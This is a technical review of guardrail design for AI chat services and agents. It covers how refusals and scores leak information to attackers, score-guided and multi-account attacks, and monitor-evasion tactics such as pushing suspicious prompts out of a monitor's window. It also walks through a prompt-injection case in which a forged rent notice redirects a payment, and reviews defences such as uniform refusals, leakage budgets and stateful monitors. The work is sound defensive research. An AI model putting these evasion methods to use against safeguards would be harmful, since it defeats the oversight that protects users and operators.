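*Escalate or Close* (2026) reports a search for attacks against Jev, the guardrail that Li and colleagues also tested. Here, Jev was used to select which web requests to pass to a second system for closer inspection. The search had access to Jev's scores and up to 300 queries per request. It succeeded for 56% of attacks that started with a score below 0.93, but for only 19% of those that started at 0.96 or above, a threefold difference with the same interface. Many of the successes were unreliable. Of the 43 requests that got past Jev, only 18 did so in most of the repeated trials, and only 4 in every trial.

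A predictive test would keep one guardrail's model and cut-off fixed and vary its interface, which could return a bare block, a block with a category, a rounded score or a full score. The researcher would measure how much each interface leaks about a stated secret, using separate queries from those in the attacks. The measurements should cover several successive responses because of cases like Hwang and Seok's.

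The researcher would then publish the predictions before running any attacks. Suppose the bare block leaks 0.05 bits per query and a pilot attack against it takes 20,000 queries. If a rounded score leaks 0.2 bits, the inverse relation predicts that an attack against it will take 5,000 queries. If the attack takes 18,000, the prediction has failed, even though every lower bound still holds.

Each interface needs an attack designed for the feedback it gives. The researcher should start from the same blocked requests on every interface, resend each successful input several times, and report the number of flagged queries as well as the total. An attack that reaches the query limit should be counted as needing more queries than the limit, since leaving it out would make the guardrail look easier to beat. The researcher should also test whether leakage predicts the number of queries needed better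 than simpler measures do, such as the starting distance from the cut-off or the success rate of blind attempts.

The test would be affordable. If attempts succeed independently at a constant rate, about 33 successful attacks per interface would give an 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference in the average number of queries. AISI spent $330 on queries for its attack on Anthropic's classifiers. At that rate, the test would cost about $11,000 and take some 22 million queries per interface. Testing a guardrail as weak as the one based on GPT-4.1-nano would take only about 900,000 queries per interface, but a relation found there might not hold for a stronger guardrail. The researcher would have to repeat the test on several guardrails, using the relation found on some to predict the results on the others.

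## Reducing what an interface reveals

A guardrail that blocks every request leaks nothing, but it is useless. An operator who wants to reveal less therefore has to decide which secret to protect and how useful the interface must remain. The operator then chooses the probabilities in the rows of the channel table so that responses reveal as little as possible about that secret while still giving honest users what they need.

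Athanasiou, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2024), in *Self-Defense*, solved a version of this problem for websites. An eavesdropper who can't read encrypted traffic may recognise a site by the size of its pages. The site's administrator can pad its pages but can't shrink them, and has no control over other sites, so can choose only that site's row of the table. Athanasiou and colleagues use linear programming, a standard way to minimise a quantity under constraints, to find the best row. In their tests on news sites, this row leaked less than the more obvious designs they compared it with.

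The same method works for refusal messages. Suppose a model refuses with message A 80% of the time and message B 20% of the time, while an output filter uses A 40% of the time and B 60%. The operator adds an input filter and can choose only that filter's messages. The attacker wants to know whether the input filter sent a refusal. Under Athanasiou and colleagues' formula, the capacity depends on how far the input filter's message probabilities are from those of the model or the output filter, whichever differs more.

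| Input filter's messages | Capacity (bits) |
|---|---|
| A new message, C | 1 |
| Same mix as the model (80% A, 20% B) | 0.485 |
| Halfway between the two (60% A, 40% B) | 0.263 |
| Best mix with at least 50% B | 0.379 |

Copying one component leaks more than aiming for a target between the two. In the last row, B contains a link for appeals and the operator wants at least half of refusals to include it, so the best mix leaks 0.116 bits more.

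Athanasiou and colleagues also point out that padding every page to the same size works if all sites do it, but a site that does it alone stands out. A standard apology used by only one layer of a safeguard would make that layer stand out in the same way. However, an operator usually controls all the layers and can change them together.

Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, propose applying a similar idea to attackers who adapt. Most of the paper is about how an AI agent should choose clarifying questions, but an appendix uses the same mathematics to model attacks. It suggests "refusal shaping", which adds a penalty for mutual information to the defender's objective, but they did not test this. *FORK* (2026) also tries to limit disclosure, through learned refusal messages. A penalty on mutual information would give too little weight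 to a rare refusal that reveals a lot, for the reason Smith gave. The paper's rule for when to stop asking questions may be more useful to operators. Under this rule, a question is worth asking only if the information expected from it outweighs the burden of asking, so an operator can deter a query by making it less informative or more burdensome. However, the rule considers only the next question, and an attacker may accept a poor query now to prepare a better one.

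### Coarser scores and uniform refusals

The simplest change is to keep the full score in the operator's logs and return only a level or a flag. This stops most attacks that came before AISI's, but does little if the attacker can get the scores elsewhere. Withholding scores also inconveniences developers who use them to choose their own cut-offs. An operator can give those developers the scores on condition that their apps don't forward them.

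Reporting a score only when it improves, as the Ladder leaderboard does for machine learning contests, would be a poor compromise. It limits the total number of bits revealed, but an attacker searching for a way past a guardrail wants to detect those improvements. The limit is also too loose, since 1,000 submissions could still reveal 183 bits, far more than the 19 that could be enough in the earlier example.

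Using the same refusal for every layer hides which layer refused. In the earlier test with WildGuard, merging the guardrail's blocks with the model's refusals cut the leakage about WildGuard's verdict from 0.86 bits to 0.24. But the wording of model refusals varies, so the operator needs another classifier to find and replace them with the standard text. If that classifier misses 5% of them, each miss reveals that WildGuard passed the prompt, but the average leakage rises only to 0.25 bits. A consistent difference, such as a header that appears only on guardrail blocks, is much worse because it affects every refusal.

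Such differences can occur outside the message. Anthropic says on a help page that Claude Opus 5 may hand a flagged cybersecurity request to an older model, but not a biology one. A caller who saw the switch could rule out biology even without a label. Bills can differ too, since Anthropic charges for early refusals in only some categories. Neither difference matters much while the company names the category, but an operator who hid it would also have to make billing and handling uniform across categories.

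### Random refusals

An operator can also add noise to the decision. The noise has to be extra blocks, because passing harmful requests at random would be dangerous. If the guardrail randomly blocks 10% of the requests it would otherwise pass, the leakage from a request with an even chance of passing falls from 1 bit to 0.76, but a pass still shows that the guardrail accepts that wording. Honest users lose a tenth of their permitted requests, about 200 times the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's final classifier flagged.

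Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, use random refusals to protect a different secret: forbidden knowledge that an attacker pieces together from permitted answers. They measure the leak by the attacker's belief p in the correct forbidden answer:

Leakage = p(after) × log₂ [p(after) / p(before)]

The first factor gives more weight to beliefs that end up strong. A rise from 10% to 90% counts as 2.85 bits, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, also ninefold, counts as only 0.03 bits. Unlike mutual information, the measure ignores confidence the attacker gains in harmless answers.

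Their mechanism returns the model's answer with probability t and an empty reply otherwise. If ε is the leakage the operator will accept per query,

t = ε / (the largest expected leakage from one answer)

or 1 if that is smaller. Over k queries, the total leakage is at most kε plus a term for answers that reveal more together than separately. That term is zero under some conditions, such as when the answers are independent of one another given the secret. The theorem covers only queries chosen in advance, so it gives no guarantee against an adaptive attacker.

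Suppose one answer can leak up to 2 bits, and the operator will accept a leak of 1 bit over k = 10 queries. Then ε is 0.1 bits per query and t, the probability of answering, is 5%. Honest users who send such requests get 1 answer in 20, which reduces their expected benefit by the same factor. An attacker who repeats a request gets an answer after 20 tries on average, which agrees with the bound because 20 × 0.1 is the full 2 bits. The guarantee therefore depends on the operator's ability to limit each attacker to k queries.

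Glukhov and colleagues also prove that, under any mechanism that meets their standard, an honest user can learn a lot only if their question differs enough from the forbidden ones or if the answers support harmless conclusions. This restricts most the people whose legitimate work overlaps with the forbidden subject. An operator would also have to know the largest leakage over all possible requests, which is impractical to calculate for a large language model.

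The paper's experiments tested the attack but not this defence. With one attacking model, combining permitted answers scored 0.95 on the leakage measure for biology questions, compared with 0.43 for a standard jailbreak method. It also triggered only 0.34 flags per attack, compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak, so an operator who relied on counting flags would have little warning of such an attack.

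### Misleading replies

An automated attack uses a refusal as a signal to keep trying. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the refusal with a reply that looks like a successful jailbreak but contains nothing harmful. Its system, ProAct, uses one model to check whether the target has refused, a second to write the false reply from a short summary of the request, and a third to judge whether the reply is convincing. If the attacker's evaluator accepts the reply as a success, the attack stops.

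The paper tested ProAct on six models with four attack methods and four sets of harmful requests. The table shows attack success rates for three of the 96 combinations, all using X-Teaming, an attack spread over several turns of conversation.

| Target and test set | Without ProAct | With ProAct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, HarmBench | 100% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, HarmBench | 77% | 13% |
| Llama-3-8B, JailbreakBench | 79% | 69% |

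The average fall in attack success ranged from 11 percentage points for GPT-5-mini, where many attacks already failed without ProAct, to 61 points for the smallest Qwen model. When an output filter could also trigger the false replies, X-Teaming succeeded at most 2% of the time against GPT-4.1-mini.

These are large effects, but the attackers did not know about the defence. An attacker who suspected false replies could check whether a reply was usable before accepting it, and keep searching if it wasn't. The test conditions also favoured ProAct, because the attacker and ProAct both used GPT-4.1-mini as their evaluator by default. In a separate check, judges based on GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 rated the false replies 4.8 and 4.5 out of 5 for compliance, so the deception isn't limited to one evaluator. It still depends on the attacker relying on an automated judge.

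Zhao and colleagues argue that ordinary refusals help attackers, and cite an attack whose cumulative success against an input filter rose from 12% at the first step to 100% at the fifth. According to the table's caption, those figures cover successful attacks only, so the total had to reach 100%. The experiment also lacked a comparison with an attacker who ignored the refusals. The claim is plausible, but this experiment provides little evidence for it.

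The ProAct paper reports no loss of usefulness, based on identical scores with and without ProAct on IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions about things like format and length. But ProAct acts only after a refusal, which these tasks seldom cause, so IFEval hardly measures the effect on the people at risk, who are honest users whose requests the system wrongly refuses. After a plain refusal, these users would know to look elsewhere, but ProAct gives them a meaningless reply that claims to answer the question, and some may act on it. Users raised the same objection to Anthropic's hidden weakening of Claude Fable 5, although they still got a weaker answer, while ProAct gives no answer at all.

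### Answers from a weaker model

Anthropic used a different approach for most of Fable 5's restricted subjects. When it launched the model in June 2026, it announced that its next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, would respond to some queries instead, including certain ones about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). The switch is meant to be safe because Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

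*Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* reports that users receive a message when the system switches to the less powerful model. The exception was the hidden safeguard for requests about building frontier AI models. When Anthropic reversed that policy, it told Fortune (2026) that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 too.

An announced switch leaks as much about the classifier's verdict as a block does, but mistakes do less damage because an honest user whom the classifier wrongly flags still gets an answer, often a good one. The operator can therefore set a stricter cut-off, which leaves attackers fewer harmful inputs that get past the classifier. VKTR reports that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, and flat refusals at anything near that rate would be hard to justify.

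Hiding the switch to the fallback model would reduce the leakage only if callers couldn't tell the two models apart by speed, style or ability, and it would again mislead honest users. The fallback model must also be capable enough to be useful but too weak to be dangerous. As models improve, the second most capable one may become too dangerous to use as the fallback.

Users of Anthropic's Fable 5 can turn off automatic switching. If they do, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message and retry it on Fable 5. This helps someone who phrased an innocent request badly, but an attacker can also edit and retry. Preventing that requires limits on the whole series of attempts.

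### A leakage allowance

An operator can limit the total number of bits that responses reveal to each account and stop responding when the account reaches the limit. The transcript bound determines how high the limit can be. If a blind attempt succeeds one time in a million, keeping an attacker's chance below 1% means allowing fewer than 10,000 possible transcripts, or about 13 bits. If each yes-or-no response counted as a full bit, every user would reach the limit after 13 requests.

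A fairer method deducts more bits for less predictable responses. Before each response, a predictor with no access to the guardrail's secrets estimates the probability q of each possible outcome. The service then deducts log₂(1/q) bits from the account's allowance for the outcome that occurs. For any given attack strategy, the predicted probabilities of all complete transcripts add up to 1, so at most 2¹³ transcripts can have a probability of 2⁻¹³ or more. These are exactly the transcripts that use 13 bits or less. The guarantee therefore still holds, provided the service stops before any response that might exceed the allowance.

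Suppose the predictor expects a block on 0.05% of ordinary requests. A pass then uses 0.0007 bits of the account's leakage limit, and a false refusal uses 11. After one false refusal the account has to close, because another could exceed the limit. Even an account with no refusals has to close after about 2,800 requests. Few paying customers would accept that, and relaxing the limit weakens the guarantee, since each extra bit doubles the attacker's maximum chance of success.

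Operators therefore rely on cruder measures, such as rate limits and bans after repeated flags, which make an attack slower or more expensive but don't bound its chance of success. Limited to 1,000 requests a day, one account would need 660 days to send the 660,000 queries that AISI used against Anthropic's classifiers.

A monitor can also look for patterns in an account's history. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) compares two such monitors. One inspects a user's most recent prompts, so an attacker can push suspicious prompts out of view by sending harmless ones. The other keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from the whole history, and harmless prompts don't displace them. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a method that looks for the gradual changes between queries that are typical of attempts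 to extract a hidden system prompt. The method needs only the incoming queries, and the paper reports much less leakage from two adaptive attacks on four models.

### Many accounts, one attacker

With 100 accounts, the 660 days shrink to less than a week. Each account has a hundredth of the queries and flags, but the attacker can combine all the responses. If the guardrail treats every account alike, the attacker learns as much from the combined transcript as from one account making all the queries.

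An operator could give each account a slightly different guardrail, so that responses to one account reveal less about the guardrails on others. But guardrails trained on similar data are likely to share many mistakes, and honest users would get inconsistent decisions.

In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) distinguish the requests that a service can link to one another from the requests whose answers reach the same person. Like Glukhov and colleagues, they studied attackers who combine permitted answers, but the distinction also applies to what attackers learn about a guardrail. They prove that a service's records can be identical whether or not several accounts share their answers, so no analysis of those records can determine whether the accounts are sharing.

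A defence can still work if honest users keep using accounts the service recognises while attackers use new ones, because the service can treat new accounts with more suspicion. It fails when honest users also use new accounts, or when attackers can retry and learn from blocks. Sun and colleagues tested ten policies, including one with exact data on what each request would provide. None stopped the attacks without blocking more than 1% of honest requests for the same information or 0.5% of unrelated ones. They conclude that an operator needs something beyond the request records, such as reliable identity checks, a cost for opening new accounts or control over how people use the answers.

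Real attackers may be less careful than the theory allows. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that groups similar conversations from different accounts. Once a group accumulates enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious examples together and decides whether they belong to one attack. The monitor adds negligible delay for about 99% of traffic. The table compares this monitor with one that judges each conversation alone, on cyberattacks that the researchers split across accounts.

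| Benign conversations per attack conversation | Attacks caught, grouped | Attacks caught, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81–87% | 75% |
| 100 | 66% | 55% |

In the second row, both monitors wrongly refused at least one request in about 1.5% of benign conversations. In the first row, the rate was 2.4% to 3.1% for grouping and 2.7% for the other monitor. With 100 benign conversations for every attack, a 1.5% rate means about three mistaken refusals for every two attacks. Attacks are probably much rarer than that in a real service, so mistaken refusals would outnumber them by far more. Brown and colleagues also found that the advantage of grouping narrows as benign traffic grows very large. They count an attack as caught if the monitor refuses any harmful request, even though the attack may still have succeeded.

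Six red-teamers then spent two months attacking the monitor. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people reused variations of the same attack under different accounts. This is encouraging for guardrails, since an attacker probing a boundary also tends to send many similar requests. However, *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) found that grouping similar queries makes iterative attacks harder but does not by itself stop attackers who adapt to it.

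### Hiding or monitoring

After attacking two companies' classifiers, AISI recommended monitoring patterns across traffic rather than relying on better judgements of single requests. This is reasonable for attacks on the decision boundary, because hiding the boundary would mean deceiving honest users, and a search that takes hundreds of thousands of queries gives a monitor plenty to detect. But AISI's accounts were exempt from bans, so its experiment doesn't show how well monitoring would have worked.

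Hiding details of a safeguard's architecture is a better choice than monitoring for attempts to discover them. Forty prompts can reveal that a guardrail exists, and a monitor is unlikely to notice so few. Uniform refusals and status codes make such tests harder from the first query, and honest users lose little by not knowing which component refused them. Unlike hiding, monitoring also requires records of what people asked. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to help it manage malicious activity.

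The two approaches can strengthen each other. In the earlier experiment on image questions, removing numerical feedback raised the average number of queries per attack from about 7 to 14. If a monitor has an independent 5% chance of catching each query, an attacker has a 70% chance of sending 7 queries undetected, but only a 49% chance of sending 14.

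## Explaining refusals to honest users

Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot what dose of a common painkiller is dangerous, and a guardrail returns a fixed apology. The nurse might get an answer by adding that the question concerns a patient, but the apology doesn't suggest this. The nurse also can't contest the decision without knowing which rule the guardrail applied. A developer whose app starts returning the same apology can't tell whether to change the app's instructions, its customers' input or the guardrail's settings.

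Honest users who reword a refused request and try again may also collect flags on their accounts.

### Measuring the loss

The false refusal rate is the share of permitted requests that a guardrail blocks. It doesn't measure what happens after the refusal, so an operator also needs the recovery rate: among tasks with at least one refusal, the share that the user still completes.

Suppose two guardrails each handle 1,000 permitted tasks. The first refuses 20 without explanation, and 5 of the affected users still complete their tasks, so 15 tasks fail. The second refuses 30 but explains why, and 24 of the affected users still complete theirs, so 6 fail. The second lets more people finish despite its higher false refusal rate. Its users may need more attempts, so the operator should also count requests per completed task.

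### How people rate refusals

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected 3,840 ratings of chatbot replies from 480 people in the United States. Each participant saw eight neutrally worded requests, each with an assigned motive. For example, a question about preventing network intrusions came from either a company's IT specialist or a hacker. For some participants, the chatbot fully answered the benign requests and refused the malicious ones, and for the others it did the reverse.

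Each participant saw four styles of refusal once each: a direct refusal, a refusal with a reason, a refusal that offered help with something related, and a partial answer that gave vague, general information without indicating that anything was missing. A Latin square, which is a rotating schedule, paired each style equally often with each of four topics, so a sensitive topic couldn't make one style look worse.

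The table shows the average change in rating compared with a full answer, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Response | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.68 | −3.45 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Explained refusal | −3.08 | −2.68 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.79 | −2.74 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Partial answer | −1.42 | −1.41 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

Adding a reason to a refusal raised its transparency rating by about 1.5 points but its helpfulness rating by only 0.6. People liked knowing why they were refused, but the reason seldom gave them what they had asked for.

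Zheng and colleagues recommend partial answers, which scored best on every scale. But participants rated these answers about as transparent as explained refusals, even though they hid that the chatbot was withholding something. The transparency scale therefore measures how open a reply seems. An honest user who mistakes a vague answer for the best one available may stop looking. ProAct's false replies create the same problem. The study didn't test partial answers in which the chatbot said what it was leaving out.

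The averages also understate the effect on honest users. In a more detailed regression by Zheng and colleagues, a direct refusal lowers helpfulness by 4.05 points for users with a benign motive and 3.30 for users with a malicious one, compared with a full answer to someone with the same motive. These figures include the coefficient for the group in which the chatbot refused benign requests and answered malicious ones, because benign requests were refused only in that group. Zheng and colleagues conclude that people with malicious motives react worse to refusals, but their conclusion leaves that coefficient out.

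Participants were playing a role and couldn't reply to the chatbot, so the study measured how people felt about a refusal but not whether they could recover from it.

### One blocked payment, three messages

*FORK*, a paper by researchers at AWS and the University of Oregon, measures recovery and attack success together. It studies AI agents that act through tools, such as a banking interface, with a guardrail that checks each action before it runs. It assumes that an attacker can read every refusal message and alter what the agent reads.

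In the main example, a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The notice raises the rent from €1,100 to €1,200, but an attacker has added an instruction to send the money to a different account. The agent tries to change both the amount and the recipient, and the guardrail blocks the change. It could then send one of three messages.

| Message | What the agent does | What the attacker does |
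|---|---|---|
| The request can't be completed | Gives up, so the rent stays at €1,100 | Learns only that the guardrail blocked the action |
| A new recipient must appear in at least two transaction records | Looks for a second record | Forges one, and the payment goes through |
| The user asked to change the amount of this payment, not its recipient | Changes only the amount | Gets no condition to satisfy |

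The second message fails because it reveals a test the attacker can pass. The third describes the user's own request, which the guardrail receives through a route the attacker can't alter.

In recorded runs of a similar scenario, the agent made the permitted change in none of five attempts with a fixed message and in four of five with FORK's messages. The agent makes different mistakes in the two runs that the paper prints in full, so those runs are more useful for illustrating the mechanism than for measuring its effect.

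### Learning what to say

FORK improves a guardrail by rewriting its instructions, without retraining the model. The researchers wrote 65 pairs of tasks, each with a permitted goal and a harmful goal in the same setting. An attacking model made five successive attempts at each harmful goal and read every refusal, while software checked which goals had been achieved. If an attack succeeded after a refusal, either the decision had been too permissive or the message had revealed too much. If the permitted task succeeded after a refusal, the message had probably helped. Language models used these lessons to write new instructions for both the guardrail and the attacker, over four rounds each.

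One learned instruction covers confidential lists, such as approved payment destinations. The guardrail may tell a user that the destination they entered isn't approved, but it must not confirm or deny any others, because a series of denials could reveal the whole list.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the guardrail, FORK cut average attack success across three agents from 78.4% to 14.1%, compared with 55.0% for the best competing guardrail. The agents still completed more than 85% of permitted tasks when no attacker was present.

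To find out what the learning contributed, the researchers compared versions of a weaker guardrail.

| Guardrail | Attack success | Permitted tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 73.8% |
| Fixed message | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Explanations under hand-written rules | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| FORK | 31.1% | 68.4% |

The hand-written rules prohibited the guardrail from revealing how it detects attacks or suggesting steps that an attacker could satisfy with a mere claim. Its explanations still raised attack success by 9 points, while task completion rose by only 1.5. FORK completed 9.8 points more tasks than the fixed message, with almost the same attack success. When the attacker couldn't see the messages during training, attack success rose to 39.5%, so the guardrail seems to need training against an attacker who exploits what it reveals.

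The test had 474 scenarios. If the results for each guardrail are independent, the 9-point rise is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 0.8-point difference between FORK and the fixed message has a 95% interval of about −5 to +7 points, so FORK's explanations could still weaken security moderately. Each trained version also comes from a single training run. A goal counted as achieved if any of five attempts succeeded, so the completion figures overstate how often a user would succeed in one try.

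### Better messages or better decisions

FORK's 9.8-point gain reflects both better messages and better decisions about what to block. The researchers separated the two effects in another experiment that used one agent, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the guardrail.

| Decisions | Message | Recovery rate | Permitted tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Fixed | 38.5% | 64.0% | 22.8% |
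| Learned | Fixed | 58.1% | 60.1% | 22.6% |
| Learned | Learned | 79.2% | 86.1% | 22.1% |

With the decision rules held constant, the learned messages raised completed tasks by 26 points and the recovery rate by 21. They also cut the number of tool calls per completed task from 25.8 to 19.0. Learned decisions alone raised the recovery rate by nearly 20 points but lowered completed tasks by 4. This can happen because the recovery rate covers only attempts that include a refusal, and changing the guardrail's decisions changes which attempts those are. Completed tasks are therefore the safer measure for comparing guardrails.

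The experiment doesn't include learned decisions with hand-written explanations, so it can't show how much of the 26 points an ordinary explanation would have achieved.

FORK also measures attack success rather than bits. In the rent example, a message that gives the payment's number, amount and recipient could easily carry more bits than the forgeable rule. But this attacker could already see the payment in the agent's records, while the rule describes how to get past the guardrail. An attacker without access to the records would learn private financial details from the safer message. A low attack success rate doesn't prove that the messages leak little, since a different attacker might make better use of them.

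These results apply less well to a chatbot, where the caller may be the attacker. The message then points back to the attacker's own request. When attackers made the requests themselves, 15% to 35% of attacks succeeded against FORK, compared with 41% to 73% against competing guardrails. But every request in that test was harmful, so the results can't show whether explanations help honest callers more than they help attackers.

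### Legal duties to give reasons

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, applies to hosting services, which store information provided by their users. A service that restricts this information because it is illegal or breaks the service's terms must give the user "a clear and specific statement of reasons". According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, the statement should cover the restriction, the grounds for it and how to seek redress. The service must also disclose any use of automated tools in the decision and explain which law or term the content broke, but the article doesn't require scores or cut-offs. Unlike a fixed apology, a refusal that names a policy category and gives a specific explanation would come close to this level of detail.

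Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, describes what appears to be the first ruling on the Digital Services Act's duty to explain restrictions to users. The social network X had made Danny Mekić's account harder to find after its automated system flagged a post linking to a news article. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that Mekić first received a general reply saying that automated systems might have restricted the account. Months later, X explained that it had wrongly associated the post with child sexual exploitation. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court awarded Mekić damages. Techdirt's *DSA Ruling* (2024) objects that the duty forces websites to explain themselves to trolls and seems to outlaw hidden restrictions even against malicious users. Guardrail operators face the same conflict, except that a troll who learns the reason for a restriction usually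 can't use it to extract dangerous information.

Whether Article 17 covers a chatbot's refusals is unsettled. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores users' prompts and the customised versions of ChatGPT they build. They acknowledge that scholars disagree on how to classify even ordinary search engines. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The designation gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with extra duties, such as assessing systemic risks, but it doesn't make ChatGPT a hosting service. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the status of the chat function itself remains open.

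Even if ChatGPT is a hosting service, Article 17 covers only information that the user provided. That includes prompts but probably not the model's replies, so an output filter could block a reply without triggering the duty to give reasons. It is also doubtful that refusing a prompt counts as a restriction, because the user can usually still see the prompt in the conversation. Suspending an account for breaking the rules is much more clearly a restriction.

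OpenAI's reporting reflects this difference. The company's report for 2024 covered ChatGPT account terminations and moderation of particular features. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* includes the chat interface, counts warnings to users as suspensions and says users can challenge certain decisions. The letter doesn't mention refusals of individual prompts, and its list of services omits the API developers use to build apps.

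Data protection law may offer users another route to an explanation. Leiden University (2025) reports that an Amsterdam court ordered X to show Mekić how it had processed his personal data, with a €4,000 penalty for failing to comply. This right applies whether or not a service counts as a host, but a request for personal data may reveal little about a guardrail's general rules.

### Fuller diagnostics for developers and testers

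Developers and security testers need to know which layer refused a request, but ordinary users don't. Mindgard points out that a tester without this information may keep adapting an attack to the wrong defence. An operator may also take a generic refusal as proof that the guardrail works when the model refused on its own. Mindgard advises operators to confirm that they can tell guardrail refusals from model refusals, and to repeat the tests whenever the model, prompts or guardrail change.

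An operator can give the same refusal every time and record the cause privately. For each decision, FORK's guardrail writes an internal explanation that neither the agent nor the attacker can read. A chatbot service could do the same and attach a random reference number to each refusal. The number leaks nothing about the guardrail if the service generates it independently of the cause. A user could quote the number in an appeal, and an authorised developer could use it to look up the record.

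Access could then depend on who is asking:

| Recipient | Information |
|---|---|
| Any user | What the user can change, how to appeal and a reference number |
| Verified developer | The layer and policy category for refusals in the developer's own app |
| Contracted tester | Scores and detailed rules, on a test copy of the service |
| Regulator | Complete records and error rates |

The Digital Services Act contains a precedent for this arrangement. Article 42(5), in the text published by the Council of the EU, allows a very large platform or search engine to remove details from its public risk and audit reports if publishing them might create significant security vulnerabilities. It must still send the complete reports to regulators and explain what it removed. The exception covers only those public reports, so a service couldn't use it to withhold a statement of reasons it owes a user under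 Article 17.

The main risk is that an attacker signs up as a developer. A record that identifies one of three layers and one of five categories can leak up to 3.9 bits, so 100 lookups a day could reveal up to 391 bits. Just 19 bits could be enough in the earlier example of a search for an input that gets through. So a daily cap high enough for developers to do their work can't guarantee safety.

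Delaying the diagnostics may not help much either. Suppose, as before, that an attacker has to find the right three of ten changes to a request, and that scores arrive a day late. The attacker can try each of the ten changes in a separate request on the first day, read the scores on the second, and combine the three that helped.

Identity checks are more promising, because a developer whose company has signed a contract has something to lose. The operator can log every lookup and investigate developers who mostly look up refusals of their own test prompts rather than their customers' requests. These checks don't stop someone who steals a developer's credentials, and they favour large companies over students and independent researchers, who may find it harder to prove they are trustworthy.

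Appeals need fewer restrictions because when a human reviewer confirms that a refusal was a mistake, the user learns one place where the guardrail is too strict, and attackers are usually looking for places where it is too lenient.
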